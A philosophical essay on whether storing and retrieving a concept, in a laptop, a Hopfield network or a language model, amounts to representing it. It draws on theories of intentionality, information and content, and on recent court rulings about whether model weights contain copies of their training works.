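# Whether Storing and Retrieving a Concept Amounts to Representing It

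## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and cognitive scientists who study mental representation ask how one thing, usually a state of a brain or a machine, can be about another. Suppose someone photographs a grey tabby cat called Ollie and saves the picture to a laptop. The camera turns the light reflected from Ollie into a string of bits, the laptop stores the bits on its drive, and a year later it retrieves them unchanged and shows the picture on the screen. Did the laptop represent Ollie at any point?

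The picture shows a grey tabby with a white bib, which is what Ollie looks like, so the bits on the drive carry a good deal of information about him. That is a reason to say the file represents him. But the laptop does nothing with those bits that has to do with cats, and it would store a tax return or a recording of rain in the same way. Ollie's owner took the picture and she, not the laptop, recognises him in it, which suggests that the file is about Ollie only because she treats it as a picture of him.

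### Four cases

The photograph is an extreme case, since the laptop gives back exactly what it received and does nothing else with it. An associative memory does a little more. The best-known kind is the network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. It stores patterns, and when given an incomplete or slightly distorted one, it can recover the most similar pattern in its store (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024). A poster from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) compares the values of the network's nodes to the pixels of a picture, and training to shaping a landscape in which every saved pattern becomes a valley. A damaged picture of Ollie is then like a ball on a slope, which rolls into the nearest valley, which stands for the whole picture. The laptop, by contrast, finds the photograph by its address on the drive. *Landauer Bound and Continuous Phase Transitions*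 draws the same contrast between memories that work by address and those that work by similarity, and only the latter can start from a noisy or partial cue.

The other two cases involve language models, so following them requires some idea of how such a model works. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer recomputes these lists, mixing in information from the other tokens, so that the list for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" stands for. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The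 result is a probability for every possible next token given the ones so far, P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again. During pretraining, an optimisation procedure gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further, or fine-tune it, on examples of prompts with suitable replies and then on people's rankings of its answers.

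Further training can also put a fact into a model. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model on a few hundred sentences about Ollie living in a lighthouse near Bergen. When someone later asks where Ollie lives, the model answers that he lives near Bergen, perhaps in words that match none of those sentences. The training changed a great many weights slightly, so nobody could find the sentence in the model the way they could find a file on a drive.

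Concept injection changes a model's activations without changing its weights. Researchers look for a concept vector, a direction in the activations associated with one concept, usually by comparing prompts that contain the concept with prompts that do not. They add the vector for *cat*, for example, to the activations while the model processes a text unrelated to cats, and then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Sometimes it names the concept. This case is odd because researchers produced the state directly, when it would usually arise from something in the text.

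### Representation, vehicle and content

The dispute over these cases is partly about the word "representation". Millière and Buckner observe that engineers who work on neural networks often call any activation pattern a representation if it correlates with some feature of the input or passes something from one layer to the next. In that sense, all four systems clearly contain many representations. Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require more, and a few reserve the word for states that a thinker can use in conscious deliberation when the object is absent, as in planning or imagining. In the intermediate sense that matters here, a representation is a state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. A road map, for example, stands for a stretch of country and is incorrect if it shows a bridge that a flood has carried away.

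A representation's vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and its content is what it represents. On a car's fuel gauge, the vehicle is the angle of the needle and the content is that the tank is half full. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that researchers also speak of vehicles when they want to leave open whether a state carries any content. This lets everyone agree that the bits on the laptop are a possible vehicle while disagreeing about whether they represent anything.

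Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* uses an adding machine to make the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content exact. Two physical states of the machine, p₁ and p₂, cause a third, p₃. A realization function maps these states to symbols s₁, s₂ and s₃, and an interpretation function maps the symbols to numbers. The machine computes addition if there is a way of mapping its states to numbers such that, whenever p₁ and p₂ map to n and m, the state they cause maps to n + m. For example, the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5. In Egan's account, a representation causes things only through its vehicle, which here is the physical state and not the number. Finding the activations that make a language model write "cat" therefore identifies a vehicle, but doesn't settle what that vehicle is about, if anything.

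Contents also differ in size. Some are whole claims, such as that it is raining or that Ollie lives near Bergen, and these are true or false. The content of a concept is smaller. In Martínez's example, the content of the concept *dog* is dogs, or the property of being a dog. A concept on its own is neither true nor false, though someone can apply it to the wrong animal. So we can test the fact trained into a model by asking whether the model has it right, but to test the concept injected into one, we have to ask what the model applies it to. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, but many hold that a system has them if it can recombine what it represents, a condition that comes from Gareth Evans. A system that meets this condition and can represent Ollie as hungry and the dog as asleep can also represent Ollie as asleep and the dog as hungry.

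Reference is the relation between a word, picture or state and the particular thing or kind it picks out. It is narrower than content, as an old example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* shows. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus. Ava sees the planet and believes that Hesperus is shining, but because she thinks Phosphorus is a different planet, she does not believe that Phosphorus is shining. So there seems to be more to what she believes than which object it concerns. A good likeness does not settle reference. If Ollie has a twin, the photograph of Ollie fits the twin just as well but still refers to Ollie.

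### Intentionality and things that do not exist

Intentionality is the general name for aboutness, and is not specifically about doing things on purpose. An intention to feed the cat has intentionality, but so do the belief that the cat is hungry and the fear that he is ill, since each is about the cat. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*, where he wrote that every mental phenomenon involves "direction toward an object" and that no physical phenomenon shows anything like it. If he was right about physical phenomena, neither a laptop's drive nor a fuel gauge has intentionality. Most later writers apply the term more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that words and pictures also have contents when people use them to convey what they have in mind. Philosophers call this borrowed aboutness derived intentionality,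 and they call aboutness that depends on no one else's use original intentionality.

Brentano also noticed that aboutness, if it is a relation at all, differs from ordinary relations. In an appendix of 1911, he pointed out that if one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both must exist, but when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, for example, though she never lived. Many accounts attribute this point to Brentano's 1874 book, where he used the phrase "intentional inexistence". Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that they misread the phrase. In 1874 it meant that the object exists *in* the mental act, and Brentano applied it to every object of thought, including real horses as well as Pegasus. The puzzle about objects that do not exist belongs to his later view.

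People think about unicorns, and language models write about them at length, although no unicorn has ever left a mark on anything. This rules out the simple view that a state is about whatever left a mark on it, as Ollie did on the camera's sensor. Any theory on which a model's states have content will need to account for such cases.

### Being wrong

Misrepresentation is representing something as other than it is. A fuel gauge stuck at half misrepresents an empty tank. The possibility of error matters here because it separates representations from plain effects, such as a puddle left by rain, which cannot misrepresent the weather.

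Martínez shows how easily a theory of representation can rule out error. His example is a toy theory, which he says nobody has ever held, that a state represents whatever caused it. He applies it to photographs, where it seems right. a photograph of a white wall under a hidden red bulb could look just like one of a red wall in ordinary light. Under the theory, any such photograph represents "a red wall, or a white wall under a red bulb". Both walls fit that description, so neither photograph is ever wrong. In Egan's example of the same problem, a large rat on a dark night sets off a state that means *cat*. Calling this a mistake requires a reason why the state means *cat* and not *cat or large rat in the dark*.

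Storage has a standard of error as well, which is easy to confuse with the standard for representation. If a fault on the drive flips some of the bits, the laptop returns a bad copy because it no longer matches the file that was saved. But a perfect copy can still be wrong about the cat. If Ollie's owner photographs him under an orange street lamp, his white bib comes out orange, and the laptop can return that picture without a single wrong bit. If she then retouches the bib to make it white, the file becomes a worse copy of the original but a better likeness of Ollie. An associative memory that repairs a damaged picture makes it match what was stored, so it would restore the orange bib.

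Some philosophers hold that a representation must also be *for* someone or something that uses it. The number of rings in a stump stands for the tree's age, more or less, but severe droughts and fires can leave a tree with fewer rings than years. A forester who counts them will then get the age wrong, but it is unclear whether the rings are wrong too. Martínez points out that nothing in the tree reads its rings. The photograph on the laptop is in much the same position as long as only the owner looks at it. The trained language model is a harder case, since whatever the fine-tuning changed does affect what the model goes on to write.

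### Four questions that people run together

Asking whether a computer "really" represents a cat can mean several things. One is whether the computer's internal state has any content at all. Martínez divides this into what makes something a representation and what determines its content, though some philosophers, including Nicholas Shea, think both must be answered together. River pebbles clearly represent nothing, and some of the activity in the brain's visual areas very probably does represent something, but cognitive scientists disagree even about the alarm calls of vervet monkeys.

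A different question is whether a state has its content independently of the people who use or interpret it. Almost anyone would say the fuel gauge has content, but it has that content because engineers built it for drivers to read. Millière and Buckner report that the philosopher Emma Borg takes a similar view of language models. She holds that their sentences mean what the same sentences mean when used by the community whose language the models reproduce, but that the models have no original intentionality. She can consistently accept that the sentences have content while denying that they have it independently of people.

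Understanding has no agreed definition, and Millière and Buckner warn that writers in different disciplines use the word for different things. But in any ordinary sense, it takes more than producing or containing something meaningful. A pupil who has learned a Latin grace by heart says something meaningful and may not understand a word of it. Understanding can also be absent when the content doesn't depend on an interpreter. Many neuroscientists hold that activity in a brain region called V4 represents the colours of things. If they are right, it did so long before there were neuroscientists to interpret it, but nobody supposes that V4 understands colour.

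The pupil is also conscious, which is one reason to keep consciousness separate from understanding. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of American adults credited ChatGPT with some degree of phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. Among philosophers and cognitive scientists, they see a consensus forming that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Even if the specialists are right, it would still be an open question whether a model's activations are about cats, just as it is an open question what goes on in the parts of the human visual system whose workings nobody experiences. Some philosophers disagree because they think all content ultimately comes from conscious experience, so a machine without experience can have borrowed content at most. They need an argument for that, since the definition of a representation does not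 include experience.

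## What storage and retrieval involve

When Ollie's owner saves a photograph of him, the laptop's file system finds free blocks on the drive, writes the bits into them and adds a line to a table that links the name "ollie.jpg" to the numbers of those blocks. To open the picture, the laptop looks up the name, goes to the blocks and reads the bits. If she renames the file "tax-return", the laptop will find it just as easily. The laptop cannot find the picture from the description "grey cat with a white bib" unless another program has labelled her pictures. Many systems also save a checksum, a short number computed from the bits, and compute it again later to detect damage.

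### An associative memory, worked by hand

A Hopfield network has no table of names. Part of the pattern serves as the cue, and the weights between the units supply the rest. A network of four units is small enough to work through on paper. Each unit has the value +1 or −1, and the pattern to store is

p = (+1, +1, −1, −1).

If +1 is white and −1 is black, this could be a picture of four pixels with a white top row and a black bottom row. The storage rule sets the weight between units i and j to w_ij = p_i p_j and leaves out any connection from a unit to itself. Two units with the same value in p therefore get a weight of +1, and two units with opposite values get −1:

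w₁₂ = w₃₄ = +1 and w₁₃ = w₁₄ = w₂₃ = w₂₄ = −1.

Suppose someone cues the network with s = (+1, +1, −1, +1), which is p with the last pixel wrong. Each unit multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight between them and adds the results to get h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j. The unit becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

| Unit | Sum | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = +1 | +1 |
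| 2 | (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = +1 | +1 |
| 3 | (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(+1) = −1 | −1 |
| 4 | (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) + (+1)(−1) = −3 | −1 |

The first three units keep their values and the fourth flips, so one update restores p. A further update changes nothing, because at p each unit's sum is 3p_i, which has the same sign as the unit. In the picture of a landscape with valleys, the height of a state is its energy, E = −Σ_{i<j} w_ij s_i s_j, which is 0 at the cue and −6 at p.

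The inverse pattern, −p = (−1, −1, +1, +1), is also stable. Each unit's sum is now −3p_i, which again matches the unit's sign, and the energy is again −6. This happens because the weights depend only on which units have the same sign as each other, and that is the same in p and −p. If the cue is (+1, −1, +1, +1), the network settles on −p, which was never stored.

These sums are the same whatever p depicts. The four values could equally be a vet's notes on whether a cat eats well, walks well, has a fever and has a cough. Then p would describe a healthy cat and −p a very sick one.

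Storing a second pattern, q = (+1, −1, +1, −1), adds its products to the existing weights. Four of the six weights cancel to 0, and the other two, w₁₄ and w₂₃, become −2. Both p and q are stable, although no weight belongs to either of them alone. But recall is less reliable than before, because the same cue now leads to p if the fourth unit updates first and to −q if the first unit does.

### Weights that hold no file

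Large neural networks also spread what they learn over shared weights, but their learning procedure is much longer. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes a technical primer on how the image generator Stable Diffusion learns, which both sides in an English lawsuit accepted. Software compresses each training picture and adds random noise to it. The network tries to predict the noise using the picture's caption, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. A single picture has only a small effect because the other pictures in its batch also influence the adjustment. Changes common to many pictures add up. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from noise and gradually removes what it predicts to be noise.

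The weights cannot hold all the pictures. Professor Brox, an expert witness in the case, calculated that the 3.44-gigabyte file of weights is about 64,000 times smaller than the training dataset of about 220 terabytes. This does not rule out that the weights hold a few of the pictures. If a picture appears in the dataset hundreds of times, training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the same direction, and the network may end up able to regenerate it closely.

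A language model can regenerate a text in much the same way. If the song's next token is the most likely one at every step, a program that always picks the most likely token will write out the whole song. The words can then be recovered from the weights, though nobody could find them there, just as nobody could find the sentences about Ollie's lighthouse.

### One string of bits, several decodings

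Even a perfect copy leaves open what the copy is about. Take the 24 bits

01000011 01000001 01010100.

A drive can store the 24 bits 01000011 01000001 01010100. A text editor that follows the ASCII standard shows them as the word "CAT". Read as a single whole number, they are 4,407,636. An image program can treat the three groups of eight bits as 67 for red, 65 for green and 84 for blue, and display one dark bluish-grey pixel. An audio program can treat them as three successive positions of a loudspeaker, lasting less than half a millisecond in total at 8,000 samples a second. The drive returns the same bits every time, so its accuracy doesn't determine which reading is correct.

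A real picture file begins with a header that marks it as a picture, but the header is itself made of bits and works only with programs that follow the convention. An encrypted file also depends on its reader. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) remark in *Use and usability* that one could say such a file represents its original contents only for people who have the key and the means to use it.

A freely chosen key can turn any file into any other file of the same length. For example, the key that turns the photograph of Ollie into an equally long recording of rain is a list of the places where their bits differ. Flipping those bits in the photograph produces the recording. The list and the photograph together contain the recording, so this doesn't show that the photograph alone contains it. But a theory of content still has to specify which decodings count, and the same problem arises again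 with the claim that a wall runs a program.

### Carrying information

Information theory offers a way to connect a state to the world without mentioning a reader. The mutual information between two variables X and Y measures how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values. Suppose Ollie is at home half the time, and a lamp on his cat flap shows green whenever he is in and red whenever he is out. The lamp then carries one bit of information about where he is. If it shows the right colour only nine times in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, and if it changes colour at random it carries none.

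If an electrician swaps the two wires, the lamp is wrong every time, but it still carries exactly one bit, because anyone who knew about the swap could work out where Ollie is. Mutual information measures how strongly two things are related, so it is the same whether the lamp is always right or always wrong. Baker and colleagues make the same point with prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer reaches left for things on the right, although the state of the visual system carries as much information about them as before.

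The measure is also symmetric, so I(X;Y) = I(Y;X). The photograph and the cat carry the same amount of information about each other, but only the photograph could be about anything. Such information is also everywhere. Baker and colleagues' examples include a heart rate, which carries information about anxiety, and green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight. Even where a state clearly does something useful, information doesn't single out one content. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one carry information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once.

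Correlations can also arise by chance. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, discuss claims that as AI models of different kinds grow, they come to represent the world in the same way. The evidence was that different models tend to treat the same pictures or texts as similar. But Gröger and colleagues, whose work Landau and Keren report, proved that more spurious correlations are possible in larger models. Once they corrected for this, many of the apparent agreements disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

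### What a state must do to count as a representation

Landau and Keren see nothing wrong with engineers using "representation" loosely, as long as nobody infers from it what a model's states are about. Baker and colleagues sort the term's uses in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels, by how much each use requires of a representation.

The least demanding sense of "representation" requires only that a state carry information. The next also requires that the system be able to use that information, which depends on the system's goals and the information's format. The retina's output carries information about which object someone is looking at, but later stages of the brain must transform it before a simple readout could recover the object. The texture of a maze's walls may be easy to read off a rat's brain activity but not help the rat find the way out. Researchers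 who use this second sense often train a simple decoder on recordings of brain activity. If the decoder can recover a feature, they conclude that other parts of the brain could too.

The third level requires that the system use the state, so that the state affects what happens next. Probes alone cannot establish this, so researchers have to intervene on the state to test it. Baker and colleagues warn against assuming that each level includes the one below. For example, brain activity that simulates a route a mouse has never taken may be useful for planning without carrying information about anything in front of the mouse.

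Some error is already possible at the second level. People often see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose a socket sets off the same activity in a face-sensitive region of the brain as a real face does. Judged by information alone, that would not be a mistake, as with the photographs of the red and white walls. But if the activity is there to help identify other people, responding to a socket is a mistake. The task determines what counts as a mistake, so this also depends on who or what sets the task.

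In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that anyone who calls a state a representation should be able to explain how it functions as one inside the system. He called this the job description challenge. A state doesn't meet it just by playing a useful causal role. A gun's firing pin, for example, reliably strikes the cartridge when someone pulls the trigger, as the designer intended, but we don't need to say that the pin represents the trigger, because the mechanics explain everything it does. Ramsey thought the same was true of many states that scientists call representations, including detectors in the brain and the knowledge supposedly stored in a network's weights. He was more willing to count states that work like maps as representations, because a map guides its user by matching the layout of what it stands for.

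The photograph on the laptop does not reach the third level because only Ollie's owner uses it. The fact trained into a model does reach that level, because training changed weights that affect the model's answers. Ramsey's challenge still applies, since those weights might only link one string of words to another.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that answers every question by retrieval alone. It stores every sensible typed conversation of, say, an hour or less that a person could have, all written in advance by programmers. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the words typed so far and prints the next line. The machine could hold a sensible conversation about anything, including cats, but Block concluded that it had no intelligence of its own and that any intelligence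 in the conversation belonged to the programmers.

No one could build Block's lookup table. If a judge had only ten sensible things to type at each of a hundred turns, the table would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's claim was that very different processes could produce the same behaviour, and that doesn't depend on whether the table could be built. Some ignore the example on the grounds that anything that could really talk this well would have to compute its answers. That is a fair reply if the question is how likely a machine that talks this well is to be a lookup table.

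He was arguing against the idea that sensible talk is enough for intelligence, but the machine is also a problem for the idea that use is enough for representation. When the judge asks where Ollie lives, the entry ending in "near Bergen" causes the reply, so the machine uses the entry, and it does so by matching letters. If the programmers had written all the conversations in a code and put translators on either side, the machine would search in the same way. Its entries are about Ollie because the programmers wrote them in English with him in mind.

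A language model can't be a table of this kind for all of its output, because it often produces sentences that aren't in its training data. It could still come close to one for a few passages that appear very often in that data.

### Where the argument fails

The argument from storage to representation can now be put in steps.

1. The system contains a state that carries information about a cat.
2. Given a suitable cue, the system retrieves that state and produces something that people recognise as being about the cat.
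3. Any state that carries information about a thing, and that a system can retrieve in this way, represents that thing for the system itself.
4. So the state represents the cat for the system itself.

The argument is valid and its first two premises are true of the laptop, but premise 3 is false. The laptop meets premise 3's conditions with a picture it doesn't use for anything, and people supply the recognition that premise 2 mentions. A Hopfield network could also meet those conditions, and its sums would be the same if the pattern were a set of medical notes. Neither the information nor its retrieval provides a standard by which the state could be wrong about the cat.

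The premise would be much more plausible if it added that the state must be able to be wrong by a standard that doesn't come from the system's users. But the conclusion would then no longer follow, because the first two premises don't show that such a standard exists. A defender would have to find one elsewhere, for example in the state's selected function. Some machines may still represent cats, but saving and returning a picture of a cat isn't enough evidence that a machine does.

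### Do a model's weights contain a copy?

In November 2025, two courts had to decide the narrower question of whether a model stores the works in its training data. GEMA, the German society that manages songwriters' rights, had sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. OpenAI argued that its models contain statistical patterns and no specific texts, and that their output results from users' prompts.

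The court largely sided with GEMA. Simple requests for a song's lyrics by title had produced long passages almost word for word, too long and complex for coincidence. According to BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, the court compared the outputs with the original lyrics to establish that the model had memorised them. It was enough that the model could generate the lyrics recognisably, and GEMA did not have to show where in the model they were. The court held that a work can be fixed in numerical probability values as well as in any other form. On this view, "Über den Wolken" ("Above the Clouds") by Reinhard Mey, one of the nine songs, is in the model. Whether the model has any state that is about clouds is a separate question, which the court did not need to address.

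The High Court in London reached the opposite result in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability AI had brought the model into the United Kingdom. As Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, the court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can count as an "article" under the law. But Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an infringing copy must at some time have contained a copy, and that the weights never had. She relied partly on Brox's evidence, which Getty had not challenged.

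The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. As Sookman explains, Getty did not claim that the weights contained a reproduction of any of its pictures. It argued that it did not need to, because making the model would have infringed its copyright if done in Britain. Getty had also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produced, so the judge did not have to rule on whether the model could reproduce a particular photograph. The Munich court, by contrast, had evidence that the model produced lyrics nearly identical to the originals.

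In such cases, it matters how much of the output the prompt already contains. The cue to the four-unit network contained three of the four values, so the network added only one. A song's title contains almost none of its lyrics, so the model must supply the rest. The same Munich court relied on the model's contribution again on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, whose software generates music. DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO* reports that GEMA's prompts contained the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. The lyrics were not at issue, and the court found that Suno's model contained reproductions of the music.

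None of this is settled. OpenAI has appealed against the first Munich judgment, which it says rests on a misunderstanding of how its models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). That appeal was still undecided at the time of the Suno ruling, which could also be appealed, Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* reported. In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy, Tobitt (2025) reports. If the Court of Appeal agrees, Getty could win without a ruling on what the weights contain.

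## Original and derived meaning

Ollie's owner saves a photograph of her cat and labels it "Ollie." The label is about the cat because she gave him that name. Her own thoughts about him seem different, since she never had to decide what they would be about. The label has derived intentionality, while her thoughts seem to have original intentionality. People who deny that computers represent anything often rely on this distinction.

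The philosophers John Searle and John Haugeland gave the distinction much of its present form. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that we say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or an adding machine knows how to add, because our tools are extensions of our purposes and we extend our own intentionality to them. He thought that such talk was only metaphor and that an adding machine literally understands nothing. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) used the term "original intentionality" for what a computer might lack. He described one possible objection to artificial intelligence, that a computer's symbols borrow their meaning from people, as smoke signals and writing do, but he was not convinced by it.

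### Three contrasts

Original and derived meaning differ in where their content comes from. The words "cat food" on a shopping list are about cat food because English speakers use them that way and someone wrote them down as a reminder. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle held that all linguistic meaning depends in this way on the intentionality of minds.

Searle often called original meaning "intrinsic", which can cause confusion because the word usually means something else. In the usual sense, a property is intrinsic if it depends only on what the thing itself is like, and relational if it also depends on other things. Being a sunburn is relational, because a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a lamp could cause a physically identical burn. But a burn can be a sunburn without anyone interpreting it as one. Content could likewise be relational without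 being derived. For example, the owner's thought may be about Ollie and not his twin because Ollie is the cat she has met.

Jafarov's (2019) account of Searle lists three kinds of intentionality: intrinsic, derived, and "as if", where there is no content at all. A thermostat shows why Searle separates the last two. The number 19 on its dial really does mean 19 degrees, but only because of the manufacturer and the people who read it. If someone says that the thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, Searle would reply that it has no thought that could have content, even derived content. The label on the photograph, like the number on the dial, has content that is real but derived.

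### The argument from assigned meaning

Many people find it obvious that no computer could have content of its own. In an encyclopedia entry from 1987, Haugeland and the philosopher Daniel Dennett trace how this impression builds up. A printed encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their own use. If someone puts the text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think there was another mind at work, but the computer is still a tool. A chess computer has states that stand for positions on the board and the goal of beating its opponent, and it still seems to be only our toy. Dennett and Haugeland call this theme persuasive but "not really an argument". It can be turned into one:

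1. A computer's symbols mean whatever its designers and users assign to them.
2. Meaning that others have assigned is not the system's own.
3. So the system itself represents nothing.

The first premise is true of the label "Ollie", but an example from Haugeland shows that it is too strong as a general claim. He imagines finding a machine that prints ordinary digits and arithmetical signs in a strange order. It uses fifteen symbols, so there are over a trillion ways to redistribute their usual meanings among them. Two of these give the following readings.

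| Output | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = ÷ 3 − 1 − 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |

Both readings turn the outputs into equations, but only the second makes them true. The second also helps predict what the machine will print. If an output begins 7 4 0 1, the second reading gives "9 − 6 =", so the next symbol should be ×, which stands for three. Whoever finds this reading has discovered something about the machine and could not have got the same result by assigning meanings at will. But the discovery may only be about what the machine's builder had in mind, so it doesn't show that the meanings are the machine's own.

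Nobody assigns a meaning to each number inside a language model. Engineers choose the training text and procedure, and researchers later try to work out what a particular pattern of activations responds to. Their interpretation can be wrong, which suggests that it doesn't determine what the pattern means. The words the model prints are more like a label whose meaning people have assigned, since English speakers had settled what "cat" means long before anyone built the model.

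The second premise confuses how a state came to have its content with what gives it that content now. Parents teach a child the word "cat" and correct her when she uses it for a rabbit. Without them she might not have the word, but once she has learned it, they can't change what she is thinking just by deciding to interpret her differently. Ollie's owner, however, can change the content of the label "Ollie" just by deciding that it will now mark pictures of her new kitten, even though every bit on the drive stays the same. Content is derived if it continues to depend on other people in this way. A system can lack this dependence even if other people designed or trained it.

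Searle thought that a manufactured machine could, in principle, have a mind. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he imagines engineers who understand the electrochemistry of consciousness well enough to build slightly conscious robots on a production line, and he finds the idea coherent. In 1980 he had written that a machine could think if it had causal powers equal to the brain's. He used the Chinese Room to argue against a different claim, that running a program is enough.

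The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. Suppose a police dog sits beside a suitcase to signal that it contains explosives. The handler chose that signal and trained the dog to give it. But the dog has also smelled something and expects to get its ball, and that expectation is the dog's own even though the handler chose the signal. Similarly, a computer's symbols could have an assigned meaning while some of its states had other content that nobody assigned.

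The conclusion also treats derived content as no content at all. For many years, charts of the Coral Sea showed a Sandy Island between Australia and New Caledonia. In 2012 an Australian research ship sailed to the spot and found open water. An outline on a chart means land only because cartographers and sailors use it that way, so the charts had derived content. But they were wrong, and sailors could not have made them right by agreeing that the island was there, because the correctness of an outline that meant land depended on whether land was there. At most, the argument could show that a computer contains representations in the way an atlas does, without representing anything on its own.

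### The coin detector that moved to Panama

Dennett was willing to say that the content of a computer's states is derived, but he denied that this makes computers different from people. His first example, which also appears in the entry with Haugeland, is a soft-drink machine with a device for accepting American quarters, which he called a two-bitser after an old name for the coin. When someone inserts a quarter, the two-bitser normally goes into a state Q and accepts it. Some worthless metal discs also produce Q, and the device occasionally rejects a good quarter. We call these mistakes because the machine's makers and owners want it to detect quarters. Without their intentions, we could just as well describe it as a detector of whatever produces Q, and then it would never accept anything wrongly.

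American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins dated 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as American quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish the two. Suppose a drinks company sends the two-bitser to Panama to collect quarter-balboas. Nothing inside it changes, but its job is now to accept quarter-balboas, so accepting an American quarter is a mistake. For Dennett, this depends on whether someone selected the machine for its new job. If the local Pepsi franchise did so, the first quarter-balboa it accepts is already a correct identification. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though somebody may soon put the machine to use.

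Believers in original intentionality can agree with all of this, because the two-bitser is only an artifact. They disagree with Dennett about Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose someone moves Jones to a planet where the fields contain schmorses, which only an expert could distinguish from horses. When he sees one, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or rightly think it is a schmorse? The believers hold that there must be a fact about which thought he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thought Jones's case was like the two-bitser's. On his view, Jones's history and the job his states do might favour one answer, but if they don't, no deeper fact settles the question.

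### A robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's second example is meant to challenge those who treat people and artifacts differently. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a capsule until 2401. You can't rely on your descendants to look after the capsule for over 400 years. A fixed installation would be simple, but it couldn't move if someone wanted to build a road through it. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot, which has to find energy and avoid danger without your help.

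Other people may have had the same idea, so the robot will have to compete with theirs for supplies or form alliances with them. It will need to learn from its errors, monitor its own states and set goals that you never considered. It could even make the disastrous decision to give up its mission because another robot had persuaded it to. Anyone who insists that artifacts have only derived intentionality must say that the meaning of this robot's plans and opinions is as borrowed as that of the label on the photograph, since you built the robot to serve your own ends.

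But Richard Dawkins had similarly described people and other organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's content is derived because the robot exists to preserve its sleeper, then human content is derived too, because our ancestors' bodies and brains evolved as ways of preserving genes. People often act against their genes' interests, for example by using contraception, but this doesn't distinguish them from the robot, which can also act against its sleeper's interests.

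This seems to make real thoughts depend on the metaphorical purposes of genes. Dennett agreed that genes can't represent or work out anything. He gave the role of designer to natural selection, which preserves features for what they do without representing any reason for preserving them. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He concluded that if any intentionality is original, it is that of natural selection, and that a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper. In a much later paper, *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, he credits natural selection with uniting the world of physics with that of meaning and purpose.

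Dennett accepted that people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean, and that sometimes there is no exact answer, though many philosophers find both consequences hard to believe. He imagined a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in its marshes. The only such gas its members have ever encountered is methane, and they know no chemistry. If they call acetylene "glug", they are mistaken if the word means methane, but not if it means any gas of that general kind. Dennett thought that nothing about the tribe settles which of these it means.

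### How his opponents answered

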